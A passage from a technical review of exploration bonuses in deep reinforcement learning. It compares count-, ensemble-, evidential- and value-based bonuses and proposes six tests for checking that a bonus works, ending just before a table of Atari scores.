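| | Bootstrapped DQN | Bayes-UCBDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | Highest value according to one random head | Highest κ-quantile across the heads |
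| Weight of a transition for each head | 0 or 1 | Exponential, with mean 1 |
| Training target | Each head uses its own next-state value | All heads share a target, based on the quantile at the next state |

With ten heads and κ = 0.85, the quantile is roughly the second-highest of the ten values. Using masks with equal chances of 0 and 1 instead of exponential weights makes little difference. The masks have a variance of 1 when rescaled to have a mean of 1, the same as exponential weights. Tiapkin and colleagues found that the two play a similar role in training.

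The shared target has a larger effect on how the heads come to differ. In Bootstrapped DQN, differences between the heads' value estimates for a later state spread to earlier states through their separate targets. In Bayes-UCBDQN, the quantile in the shared target carries optimism about later states back to earlier ones, but the heads can differ only in their starting weights and in how they weight the data.

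### What the deep version leaves out

A deep RL agent cannot store an imagined transition for every state-action pair, because it will never visit most of them. The published algorithm instead adds one with probability ε at each step, for the current state and a random action, and gives it a fixed high target. But training tended to become unstable when ε was much above zero, and the best target seemed to differ between games. Tiapkin and colleagues suspect that the high targets act as outliers in a squared loss. They set ε to 0 in all their Atari runs, so the reported results come from agents trained without imagined transitions.

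Without them, the method loses its optimism on the first visit and much of it later. In a table, every weighted average of a single target equals that target, so all the draws agree after one visit. An agent that got 0 from the better of the two buttons in the first section would value that button at 0 and never press it again. The heads of a network still disagree, as OB2I's do, but their disagreement doesn't measure how much data the agent has. Random prior functions, which add a fixed random function to each head, are one way to preserve some of the disagreement.

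The second count-dependent ingredient is also missing, because κ stays at 0.85 throughout training. The informal argument for this value fails for longer episodes. It matches the quantile to a bonus of 1/√n, which gives κ = 1 − e^(−2/H²) for episodes of length H. This is about 0.86 for one-step episodes but 0.002 for the 30-step episodes in the paper's table experiment.

With these changes, the method no longer has a regret guarantee. It is still a sensible way to make an ensemble disagree about states with varied outcomes, but its quantile level must be tuned.

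### Results in a gridworld and on Atari

Tiapkin and colleagues first tested the table versions in a gridworld with five connected rooms and 129 states. The agent starts in the middle room and has 30 steps, and a tenth of its moves go in a random direction. A reward of 0.1 in the leftmost room can distract the agent from a reward of 1 in the rightmost room.

Averaged over four runs, the version with stored weights had about the same regret as posterior sampling, which draws one random model from a Dirichlet posterior in each episode and follows the best policy for it. Bayes-UCBVI with fresh weights did slightly worse, and UCBVI did much worse than all three, even with a bonus far below its theoretical size. The quantile agents used one imagined transition per pair and r₀ = 1, so their settings did not meet the theorem's conditions either.

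The deep versions were trained on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with ten heads and three runs per game. Bootstrapped DQN reached a median score of about 70% of human performance. Bayes-UCBDQN scored about the same, with a very small lead at the end, and both did better than Double DQN, a standard agent without an ensemble. The median over 57 games depends little on the few that are hard to explore, so this comparison cannot show whether the quantile helps in those games.

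Two further tests suggest that optimism contributed little. Performance changed little for κ between 0.5 and 0.9, even though at 0.5 the agent acts on the median head, which adds little optimism. Using 20 or 100 heads instead of ten slightly lowered the scores, although more heads should estimate a quantile better. The advantage over Double DQN may therefore come mostly from training several heads. These results give someone who already runs Bootstrapped DQN little reason to switch.

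### Bonuses from the Dirichlet's variance: EUBRL

An agent can also compute its uncertainty from the posterior and put it into the reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, do this in a way that also reduces the weight of unreliable reward estimates. With r̂ as the estimated reward, E as the uncertainty and E_max as its highest value, their agent plans with the reward

(1 − u)·r̂ + u·E, where u = E/E_max

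For an untried action, u is 1 and the estimated reward has no influence. As data accumulate, u falls towards 0 and the estimate comes to dominate. E is a scale factor η times the sum of two standard deviations, one for the transitions and one for the reward.

The transition part comes from the Dirichlet posterior. Summed over next states, the variance of the probabilities is (1 − Σmᵢ²)/(α₀+1). For random transitions it falls as 1/n, so its square root falls as 1/√n, like a standard count bonus. If an action always leads to the same state, 1 − Σmᵢ² also shrinks, and the square root falls as 1/n. The reward part can compensate for this faster decline, because with a normal prior on the average reward and a known noise level, it falls as 1/√n whatever the agent observes. The more flexible normal-gamma prior estimates the noise from the data. Ma and Lee prove that their guarantee can fail under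 this prior when rewards are deterministic, but they use it in their experiments because it adapts better to different environments.

The formula changes the reward by u(E − r̂) relative to r̂, which is negative once E is smaller than the estimated reward. With E_max = 2 and r̂ = 0.8, the agent plans with a reward of 2 before the first visit, 0.9 when E has fallen to 1, and 0.74 when E is 0.2. In the last case, the remaining uncertainty lowers the planned reward below r̂. The added term u·E is proportional to E², so it falls as 1/n when E falls as 1/√n.

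To compensate, the proofs use a large η, which keeps E above the highest possible reward for a set number of visits to each pair. When T is large and the required accuracy is high, EUBRL with η chosen for that accuracy achieves the best possible rates, up to logarithmic factors, for both regret and the number of poor steps. Ma and Lee also prove that the agent can fail permanently with η = 1 and a confidently wrong prior.

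Their example has two buttons that give a reward of 0 or 1. The agent's prior for each is a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet with two outcomes) with both parameters equal to a large number, such as 100. E is the variance. An untried button then has a planned reward of 0.0012. The agent picks a button at random, and one press raises its planned reward to about 0.0037, whatever the outcome. If that button is the worse one but still gives a reward of 1 reasonably often, the agent will probably press it forever. To avoid this, E_max should be larger than the reward of any action the agent has already tried.

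On small tabular problems, EUBRL matched or beat the older methods. On a noisy five-state chain, averaged over 500 runs of 1,000 steps, it earned 3,473, against 3,462 for MBIE-EB and 3,158 for posterior sampling. Its standard error was 16, so the lead over MBIE-EB could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer in larger problems. A version with a more exploratory prior solved a noisy variant of *DeepSea* in all 20 runs at every size tested. Ma and Lee did not test EUBRL with neural networks. They say one of the main obstacles is the lack of a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate that doesn't rely heavily on sampling.

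### Information gain needs a square root

The agent can also use a Dirichlet posterior to compute how much it expects to learn from one more transition. With S possible next states, this information gain is about (S−1)/(2n) after n visits, or 0.02 with five states and 100 visits. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that it shrinks too fast to serve as a bonus. They construct a four-state problem in which a greedy agent that uses a fixed multiple of the information gain as its bonus has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently abandoning the best action.

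Its square root falls as 1/√n. Multiplying this square root by the range of next-state values and a logarithmic factor gives a valid bonus, apart from a small 1/n correction. The regret bound is larger than that of Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of next states an action can lead to, so computing information from the posterior brings no benefit for a fixed task.

The ranking changes if an adversary chooses each episode's reward function after seeing the agent's data. A quantile is reliable for any one reward function chosen in advance, but the data are always misleading about some reward function, and the adversary can pick that one. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the regret of Bayes-UCBVI can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The square root of the information gain, with a uniform prior, covers all reward functions at once and keeps regret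 of order √T. This could matter for an agent that sets its own goals based on what it has seen.

### Networks that output Dirichlet parameters

An *evidential network* is trained to predict the posterior directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method for classification. The network outputs a non-negative number for each class, called its *evidence*, and adding a prior weight to each number gives the Dirichlet parameters. The uncertainty is the prior's share of the sum of these parameters. With three classes, a prior weight of 1 each and evidence of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the uncertainty is 3/4.4 = 0.68. With ten times the evidence, it is 0.18.

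One pass through the network gives both the prediction and its uncertainty, so this takes much less computation than an ensemble. For transitions, the classes would be next states or groups of next states. For a numerical target such as a Q-value, evidential networks use a different distribution, usually the normal-inverse-gamma.

In a real Dirichlet posterior, the evidence is the visit count. Whether this holds for a network's evidence depends on its training loss. Suppose the network minimises the average over its data of −ln p_y plus a penalty, where y is the observed next state and p is a draw from the predicted Dirichlet. The penalty is c times the predicted Dirichlet's KL divergence from a uniform Dirichlet prior. If the network is flexible enough to fit each state separately, the evidence that minimises this loss totals exactly 1/c. With c = 0.01, the network outputs 100 units of evidence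 for a state whether the agent has visited it once or 10,000 times. Without the penalty, infinite evidence minimises the loss in both cases.

This happens because more data with the same proportions multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which doesn't move its minimum. The evidence would match the counts if c were 1/N(s) for each visit to state s, because the penalty would then add up to one per state, but an agent that could set c this way would already know N(s) and wouldn't need the network to estimate it.

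One reply to this objection is that networks rarely reach the minimum of their loss. If evidence starts low and grows with each update, often-visited states will have more of it, which can be enough to rank states by novelty. The growth then depends on the learning rate and the amount of training, as the RND error does. Another reply is to include unfamiliar inputs in training and teach the network to output no evidence for them, an approach that Gao and colleagues list as a branch of the field. This helps to separate new states from familiar ones, but it does not distinguish a state visited ten times from one visited a thousand times.

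The most direct support comes from Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022). *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* combines deep Q-networks with four ways of estimating uncertainty: dropout, ensembles, deep kernel learning (a Gaussian process on features from a network) and evidential networks. The paper rates evidential networks as the only method whose uncertainty shrinks as the agent sees more data. However, its criterion is that the agent should become more confident the longer it trains in an environment, so evidence that merely grows with training time would meet it, whether or not that evidence followed the counts.

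The low rating for ensembles is also less well supported than it appears. Charpentier and colleagues base it on a lack of explicit evidence that ensemble uncertainty shrinks with more data. But for linear models trained on separate random noise, it follows from the least-squares formula that the uncertainty shrinks at the same rate as the elliptical bonus.

An evidential output is therefore safer to use as a novelty score with a tuned β than as N in β/√N. To test whether a particular network's evidence behaves like a count, one can train the network on a dataset in which one state appears 10 times and another 1,000 times, with the same proportions of outcomes. If it does, the total evidence for the second state should be about 100 times that for the first.

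## Turning uncertainty into action: reward bonuses and value bonuses

An uncertainty estimate only helps exploration if it changes what the agent does. A reward bonus adds the estimate to the reward, so it affects the agent's choices only after the agent has learned action values that include it. A value bonus is added directly to the action values when the agent chooses an action. Two agents with the same uncertainty estimate can therefore explore very differently depending on which bonus they use.

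### How many updates the first action needs

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 0.1, which the agent already knows. Going right leads through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. In one early episode the agent went right three times, and the step from s₂ to s₃ earned a bonus of 1. The other estimates are zero, γ is 0.9, and each update sets an estimate equal to its target.

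One-step Q-learning, which DQN uses, carries value back one state per update. One update raises the value of going right in s₂ to 1, the next raises it in s₁ to 0.9, and a third raises it in s₀ to 0.81. The agent prefers going right over going left in s₀ only after that third update. If the agent replays the three steps in the order they happened, learning this preference takes seven updates, because value moves back only one state per pass. In reverse order, it takes three. A neural network needs many more updates because each one moves the estimate only slightly, and the bonus may have shrunk by the time its value reaches s₀.

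A value bonus on going right in s₀ can change the first action without any update. But if it depends only on how often the agent has gone right in s₀, it soon fades, even if an action in s₃ is still untried. To draw the agent towards distant novelty, a value bonus must also be included in the learning targets, or the agent must learn it as a long-term value.

### Actions the agent has never tried

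The count formula gives an untried action a very large bonus, but an agent trained with reward bonuses receives that bonus only after taking the action. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* illustrates the problem with one state and two actions with rewards of 0.1 and 1. If both estimates start at zero, a greedy agent picks one action at random, that action's estimate rises above zero, and the agent never tries the other. A reward bonus makes this worse because it raises the estimate of the action the agent has already taken.

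Tabular methods avoid the problem by giving untried actions high values. For example, UCB-H, a form of Q-learning, starts every value at H, and the first update replaces that value completely. This is equivalent to starting at zero and adding H to every action with no visits. Neural networks do not keep such a starting value. In the paper's experiment, ten small networks started with an output of 3, and training them on a few data points also changed their predictions away from the data, differently in each network.

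The paper's own method, OPIQ, adds optimism outside the network, as a bonus of C/(N+1)^M on each action value, where N is the action's visit count or pseudo-count. With M = 2, the bonus is C for an untried action, C/4 after one visit and C/9 after two. OPIQ uses the increased values both to choose actions and to estimate the next state's value in its training targets, so an untried action in s₃ also raises the values of actions that lead to s₃.

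OPIQ still needs a reward bonus. Its tabular version matches the regret rate of UCB-H when M is at least 1, but the term it adds to the Q-values then shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, too fast to cover sampling error. The paper proves that without the reward bonus, or without optimism when choosing actions, regret can grow in proportion to T on simple problems.

### Random prior functions

An ensemble can be optimistic about untried actions without using counts. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer give each member a random prior function p, a network whose random weights never change. The member's value estimate is f + cp, where f is a trainable network and c sets the scale of the prior. Training adjusts f to fit the sum to the targets, so f compensates for p where the agent has data, but elsewhere the estimate still depends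 on p.

Priors matter most before the agent has found any reward. An ordinary ensemble can then learn to predict zero for every action, even untried ones. With priors, some members will probably rate an untried action highly. If the estimates of two untried actions are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the higher one averages 0.56, so a new state looks worth visiting even though every observed reward was zero. As in Bootstrapped DQN, the agent follows one random member for a whole episode, which lets it complete a long route to a state that member rates highly.

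Osband and colleagues tested this on a version of *DeepSea* with up to 60 rows, using 20 ensemble members and five runs. Only the ensemble with added priors scaled to the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as the cube of the grid size, whereas the number of episodes random exploration needs doubles with each extra row. Penalising each member's distance from its random starting weights barely helped, although in linear models this is equivalent to adding a prior function. Osband and colleagues suggest that in a large network, a penalty on the weights does little to constrain the outputs.

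In another test, agents had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart, with a small penalty for moving the cart. Only the agent with priors earned a positive reward.

### VBE: learning a value bonus from random functions

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses random functions to build a value bonus. Its method, VBE, draws several random action-value functions, each a fixed network f that assigns a number to every state-action pair. For each f, a second network g learns to predict those numbers, but it learns them from rewards, as an ordinary value network would. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

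r = f(s,a) − γf(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action with the highest ordinary Q-value in s′.

These rewards make f the correct value function. Suppose f is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 at the three steps of an episode, and γ is 0.9. The rewards are 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23, and 0.3 for the last step. Their discounted sum is 0.35 + 0.9×0.23 + 0.81×0.3 = 0.8, which is f at the first step. The intermediate terms cancel for any episode length.

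VBE can therefore compute the error |g − f| exactly at every state-action pair, since f is the correct value. The error can fall to zero because g has the same architecture as f. If VBE had drawn the rewards at random, the true action values for those rewards would be unknown, and g might be unable to represent them. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c·max|g − f|, where the maximum is over the ensemble. Since VBE trains only one g at each step, it needs about twice the computation of Double DQN, whatever the size of the ensemble.

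Training g on f directly would be simpler, but the error at the start would disappear before the agent had explored what comes later. When g is trained on the rewards instead, an update that moves it all the way to its target leaves an error of γ times the error at the next step. If γ = 0.99, an error of 1 fifty steps ahead leaves an error of 0.61 at the start. The bonus lasts until g has learned the whole route, provided the route follows the actions with the highest ordinary Q-values.

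The paper proves that with a large enough c, the initial value of any given pair exceeds a chosen level with high probability. The proof needs at least eight random functions for a probability of 95%. With 20 functions, 50 features and a level of 1, the proof requires c to be about 5, while the *DeepSea* experiments used c = 1. The errors always shrank to zero in the experiments, but no theorem guarantees this while the policy is changing.

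### How well VBE explores

The first experiment measured coverage in *DeepSea* without rewards. The agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right, so a grid of size 50 has 1,275 reachable states. Over 10,000 episodes, VBE visited every state at every grid size, even with a single random function. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors did so only at sizes 30 and 35. ACB and RND, which give reward bonuses, did not fully cover any grid. At size 50, all methods quickly reached about 300 states, but ACB then almost stopped finding new ones and RND found them very slowly. A version of VBE that trained g directly on f visited more states than ACB and RND but fewer than full VBE.

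ACB and RND may have failed partly because of how the test used them. In another experiment, with linear models, both failed when future bonuses were estimated under the policy that was greedy for the ordinary reward. Without rewards, that policy is arbitrary, so the bonuses it would collect are a poor guide to exploration. When all three methods used a policy that also sought bonuses, ACB and RND beat VBE. The bias term in these models may also have helped, because it lets a bonus in one state raise the estimates of untried actions in other states. In their original form, with PPO as the learning algorithm, ACB and RND also covered much more of *DeepSea*, though still not all of it.

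When the tasks included rewards, VBE learned fastest and reached the best final performance on four classic tasks: *DeepSea*, RiverSwim, the car-on-a-hill task, and a navigation task with noisy movement and puddles that carry a penalty. ACB and RND never learned the car task. The results are averages over 30 runs, or five for *DeepSea*, with the bonus scale and ensemble size tuned for each method and task.

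VBE's clear advantage on small problems has not carried over to games with images. In tests on six Atari games, with three runs each, VBE beat Bootstrapped DQN in all six, but RND did about as well as VBE in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Q\*bert* and slightly better in *Pitfall!*. ACB overtook VBE late in *Gravitar*, and no method did well in *Private Eye*.

### Carrying bonuses back faster

Mixed Monte Carlo updates carry a reward bonus back many steps at once. They replace the one-step target with a weighted average:

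target = (1−w)·(one-step target) + w·(discounted rewards actually received until the end of the episode)

In the chain from s₀ to s₃, the received rewards at s₀ include the bonus of 1, discounted to 0.81. With w = 0.2, a single update raises the value of going right to 0.16, which is more than the 0.1 on the left.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested DQN with and without the PixelCNN bonus and mixed updates. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither helped much alone, but together they led to rapid progress. A bonus that fails with one-step updates may be a good bonus whose effect propagates too slowly. In *Bank Heist* and *Time Pilot*, however, mixed updates alone produced most of the improvement, so anyone who compared the combined method only with plain DQN would wrongly attribute that improvement to the bonus.

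Mixed updates hurt performance in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*. The rewards that follow an action depend on what the agent did next, including mistakes its current policy would avoid. When the agent replays old episodes, this dependence can keep its value estimates from converging to those of the best policy.

Bai and colleagues' OB2I instead replays a whole episode backwards, so that each step's target uses the value just computed for the step after it. The target includes a bonus for the current step. It also includes one for the best next action, unless the agent took that action, in which case its value already contains a bonus. Updating a network on so many related steps can be unstable, so OB2I takes the average of each newly computed value and the old estimate. This halves the effect of a bonus at every step back, leaving about a thousandth after ten steps, so distant bonuses still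 need many passes.

Scores in three of the games on which Bai and colleagues tuned the bonus show how the parts combine:

| | *Freeway* | *Q\*bert* | *Space Invaders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.3 | 2,207 | 650 |
| Bonus only | 20.5 | 3,285 | 732 |
| Backward updates only | 21.5 | 3,588 | 814 |
| Both | 32.1 | 4,275 | 905 |

In *Freeway*, the bonus adds 2.2 points with ordinary updates and 10.6 with backward updates. In the other two games, combining the bonus with backward updates gives roughly the sum of their separate gains, or less.

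### Choosing the size of the bonus

A reward bonus usually needs a much smaller coefficient than a value bonus because it adds up over time. A constant bonus of b per step adds b/(1−γ) to the value, or 100b when γ = 0.99. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00005 because Atari episodes can last thousands of steps.

Dividing the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation makes β easier to transfer between tasks. However, exploration may then never fade, because if all bonuses halve, their standard deviation halves too, and the normalised bonus returns to its old size once the running estimate catches up.

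Published coefficients are comparable only when the normalisation is the same. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* lists E3B coefficients of 1 on MiniHack with normalisation and 0.000003 on VizDoom without it. In the paper's own experiments, raising E3B's normalised coefficient from 0.003 to 0.03 increased one agent's success rate from 30% to 48%. At 0.1, learning collapsed, but this test had only one short run for each of two agents.

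The best size also depends on the task. For VBE, larger bonuses and ensembles helped in RiverSwim but hurt in the car and puddle tasks, which need less exploration.

### Separate values and separate policies

An agent can learn one value function for the task reward and another for the bonuses, then add them when it acts. The two can then use different discount factors, and the bonus value function can count bonuses from later episodes. Separating them does not by itself make the agent optimistic about untried actions, because the bonus value function still learns only from bonuses the agent has received. For a fixed policy and the same discounting, the sum equals what a single value function would learn from the combined reward.

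In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) tested separate value functions for the task reward and the bonus, with one policy that maximised their sum. This never outperformed adding the bonus to the reward. Their main method, DEEP, also separates the policies, training a task policy only on the task reward and an exploration policy only on the bonus. To act, the agent samples several actions from the task policy, then picks one with probability proportional to its probability under the exploration policy. After training, it uses only the task policy.

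DEEP also recomputes each bonus when it replays a step. Many agents instead store the bonus from the time of the visit, which goes out of date. After 100 visits to one state-action pair, a count bonus with β = 1 should be 0.1, but the 100 stored bonuses average 0.19. An agent that learns from the stored bonuses therefore returns to familiar places too often. DEEP trains its exploration policy with larger and more frequent updates to keep up with the changing bonus. It also gives untried actions the highest possible exploration value.

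Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP on four simulated control tasks and on harder versions with sparse rewards and restricted starting positions, with eight runs each. Adding the bonus to the reward hurt performance in two of the original tasks and made no difference in the other two. It helped in two of the harder versions and hurt in two. DEEP never did worse than the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and it learned much faster in the harder versions.

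DEEP needs an algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, and it tends to ignore actions that the task policy almost never takes. These experiments used short lists of numbers as observations, so they did not test how well DEEP works with images. In one test, random actions found a tiny goal near the start sooner than DEEP, which moved on to cover more distant states.

### Resetting the bonus each episode or never

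A global bonus counts visits over all of training, while an episodic bonus resets its counts each episode. Henaff and colleagues compared them in MultiRoom, where the agent must cross several rooms with lava walls to reach a goal. They based both bonuses on the agent's position and varied the number of different maps.

| Number of maps | Score with global bonus | Score with episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
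| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With many maps, visits to a position on one map use up its global bonus before the agent reaches another map where that position matters. But a global bonus can work on changing maps if its features mean the same thing on all of them. For example, a message that a door has opened is a sign of progress on any map. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, with a new map every episode, the global bonus scored 0.99 and the episodic bonus 0.59.

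When it is unclear whether a global or an episodic bonus suits the task, multiplying the two is a reasonable default. The product scored 0.83 in MultiRoom with positions and 0.91 on the fixed map with dead ends, where the episodic bonus alone failed. Across 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's significantly improved on E3B, while adding them did not. The global bonus shrinks during training and the episodic one does not, so the episodic bonus soon dominates their sum. The product does not always match the better bonus. In the Habitat buildings, it did better than RND but worse than E3B alone.

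### When a bonus changes which policy is best

An episodic bonus returns in every episode, so it can permanently change which policy is best, whereas a global bonus that fades distorts the agent's goal only temporarily. Suppose an episode lasts at most 50 steps and each new state earns a bonus of 0.03. The agent can go left for ten steps to reach a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or go right through 50 new states. Without discounting, going left earns 1.3 and going right earns 1.5, so the best policy for the combined reward goes right and never collects the task reward.

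Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any fixed function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* points out that the E3B and NovelD bonuses do not have this form. The paper tested both on tasks that require memory, with six types of network and ten runs per combination.

In one task, the agent must find an invisible path to a goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The table gives success rates for two of the networks, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) and RetNet (a newer type of sequence model).

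| Reward besides 1 for reaching the goal | LSTM, no bonus | LSTM with E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet with E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 17% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.1 per step of progress along the path | 26% | 18% | 75% | 61% |
| A small reward for revisiting squares | 6% | 18% | 7% | 55% |
| A small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 17% | 0% | 55% |

E3B lowered success when the task reward already guided the agent along the path. The bonus may have changed which policy was best, or it may have interfered with learning. The paper did not compute the best policy for the combined reward, so either explanation is possible. NovelD, which gives a bonus only the first time the agent visits a state in each episode, did less harm.

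In the last two rows, the extra reward is too small to change the best policy, yet agents without a bonus rarely or never succeed. With the penalty, they learn to stay on familiar safe squares and never find the goal. NovelD still got agents exploring, though its average bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty, so a bonus doesn't have to outweigh every penalty to be useful.

The network must be able to remember the path that exploration finds. With no extra reward, E3B raised RetNet's success rate by 40 percentage points but the LSTM's by only 3, and the success rate of a network without memory fell from 6% to zero. In a task that required remembering a single object, E3B raised both the LSTM and RetNet from chance level (50%) to above 90%. It made almost no difference when the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols that appeared regardless of its actions, because there was nothing to explore.

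## Checking that a bonus works

The final score alone rarely shows whether an exploration bonus works, because the score also depends on how strong the learning algorithm is. The six tests below separate the bonus's effect from the algorithm's. They are best run in order, because later results are hard to interpret if the bonus fails an early test.

### 1. Compare the bonus with known counts

A bonus can be tested on a problem with few enough states, say a few hundred, for the program to keep exact visit counts. The agent still gets the same kind of input as in the real task, such as images. A policy that visits some states far more often than others collects the data, and each state's bonus is then plotted against 1/√N, where N is its visit count. For a count-based bonus, the points should lie close to a straight line through the origin. The slope doesn't matter, because β can correct it.

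Dividing the bonus by 1/√N makes faults easier to see. The numbers in this table are invented, with that ratio in brackets.

| Visits N | 1/√N | Good bonus | Faulty: levels off | Faulty: falls too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 (0.41) | 0.40 (0.40) | 0.40 (0.40) |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.19 (0.38) | 0.21 (0.42) | 0.10 (0.20) |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.10 (0.40) | 0.13 (0.52) | 0.025 (0.10) |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.052 (0.42) | 0.11 (0.88) | 0.006 (0.05) |
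| 256 | 0.0625 | 0.024 (0.38) | 0.11 (1.76) | 0.0016 (0.03) |

A good bonus has a nearly constant ratio. If the ratio rises, the bonus keeps drawing the agent back to familiar states, as happens when a density model has a constant learning rate. If the ratio falls, exploration may end too early.

States with equal counts should also have similar bonuses. If those bonuses differ by a factor of two, you can't use them to tell 10 visits from 40. CFN with 20 coins passes this check easily, since its error is about 16%. Ensemble disagreement and RND errors don't have to follow 1/√N, but they should fall with visits and stay high in states the agent has never reached.

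### 2. Score the same old states again during training

One way to check a bonus is to save a few hundred states that the agent visits early in training and recompute their bonuses at regular intervals, without adding the states to the counts or training data again. An exact global bonus cannot rise, because visit counts never decrease and adding φφᵀ to Λ never increases the elliptical bonus of a fixed vector.

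If the bonuses of the saved states rise, either the features have changed or the network has forgotten the states. For a covariance bonus, this can be checked by rebuilding Λ from stored visits with the current features. If the bonuses then drop back, the changed features caused the rise. RND and CFN have no such matrix, so a rise in their bonuses points to forgetting or to a change in how the program scales the inputs. The bonus should be measured before normalisation, because dividing by a shrinking standard deviation also makes it rise.

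The average bonus of the states the agent is currently visiting is not a reliable check, because it can rise simply because the agent has reached new states. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), the bonus jumped after about 20 million steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*, when the agent entered a region it had never seen.

### 3. Add a source of pure noise

One way to test a bonus is to add something random that the agent can avoid and cannot learn from, such as a wall of flickering pixels or an action that replaces the observation with a random picture, and record how much time the agent spends on it. A working bonus may attract the agent at first, but the time should soon fall to the level of an agent without a bonus. If the agent keeps returning, the bonus is rewarding randomness.

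Hou and colleagues gave the agent in a car-on-a-hill task an extra action that freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share of bins each agent visited, averaged over five runs. Their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), rewards the recent fall in a model's prediction error. Pure noise never becomes more predictable, so it should earn nothing on average.

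| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 77% | 67% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error on features that predict actions | 91% | 13% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added. However, it covered less than the ensemble without noise, and its lead with noise is well within the variation between runs. A drop in coverage also doesn't prove that an agent sought out the noise. Any positive value of the extra action freezes the car, so an agent acting at random would waste about half its steps. The test should therefore measure time spent on the noise and include an agent without a bonus.

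### 4. Measure coverage with no reward

With the task reward switched off, the number of distinct states the agent reaches should keep rising until few reachable states remain unvisited, and it should clearly exceed the number reached by random actions. If the count levels off early, as it did with ACB on *DeepSea*, the bonus fails this test. If it passed the first two tests, the likely cause is that its effect spreads too slowly through the value estimates, or that the agent isn't optimistic about untried actions.

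When checking a bonus, it is better to define states by what matters in the task, such as the agent's position, than by the bonus's own hash codes or features, which would hide any differences that the bonus ignores.

All the methods in a comparison should use the same learning algorithm. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, for every method and runs each method five times. However, some methods have to be modified to fit. SOMBRL, one of the competitors, normally trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment. Here it only supplied a bonus to SAC, so its results may not reflect the original method.

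### 5. Compare with ε-greedy on easy tasks as well as hard ones

A bonus can distract an agent from rewards that are easy to find. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested for this on *Pong*, where random exploration is enough and a bonus can only do harm. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that intrinsic rewards can hinder learning when task rewards are frequent.

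With the same bonus weight β on every task, a good bonus matches ε-greedy on easy tasks and beats it on several hard ones. A bonus fails if it greatly improves the score on one hard task but lowers it on others. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding an RND bonus to PPO greatly improved the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* and greatly reduced it in *James Bond*.

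### 6. Check that the bonus fades and the final score does not suffer

To check whether the bonus fades, you can plot it as a share of the total reward. A global bonus should shrink towards zero, but only after coverage has levelled off. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one. To test for this, you can copy the agent late in training, set β to zero in the copy and continue training both. If the copy's task score rises above the original's, the bonus was lowering the agent's score. Episodic bonuses never fade, so this comparison matters more for them than the plot.

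EIPO, a method by Chen and colleagues, automatically adjusts the balance between the task reward and the bonus. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus. When the second policy earns less task reward than the first, EIPO increases the weight of the task reward in the second policy's training. They report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. However, EIPO estimates each policy's performance from data that the other collected, and these estimates are accurate only while the two policies behave similarly.

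### A re-test of Atari bonuses with a common agent

Two papers made the most thorough use of the fifth test by comparing several bonuses on one learning algorithm. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison in an earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), to 60 games.

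Every agent used Rainbow, an improved DQN that learns from several steps at once and replays surprising transitions more often. Each trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game, and its actions sometimes repeated at random. The comparison covered four bonuses: CTS pseudo-counts, PixelCNN pseudo-counts, RND, and ICM. It also included plain ε-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the network's weights instead of a bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was standard practice, and kept those settings for all the other games.

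The table gives final scores on the seven sparse-reward games that researchers considered hard to explore. The last row covers all 60 games and is counted from the published scores.

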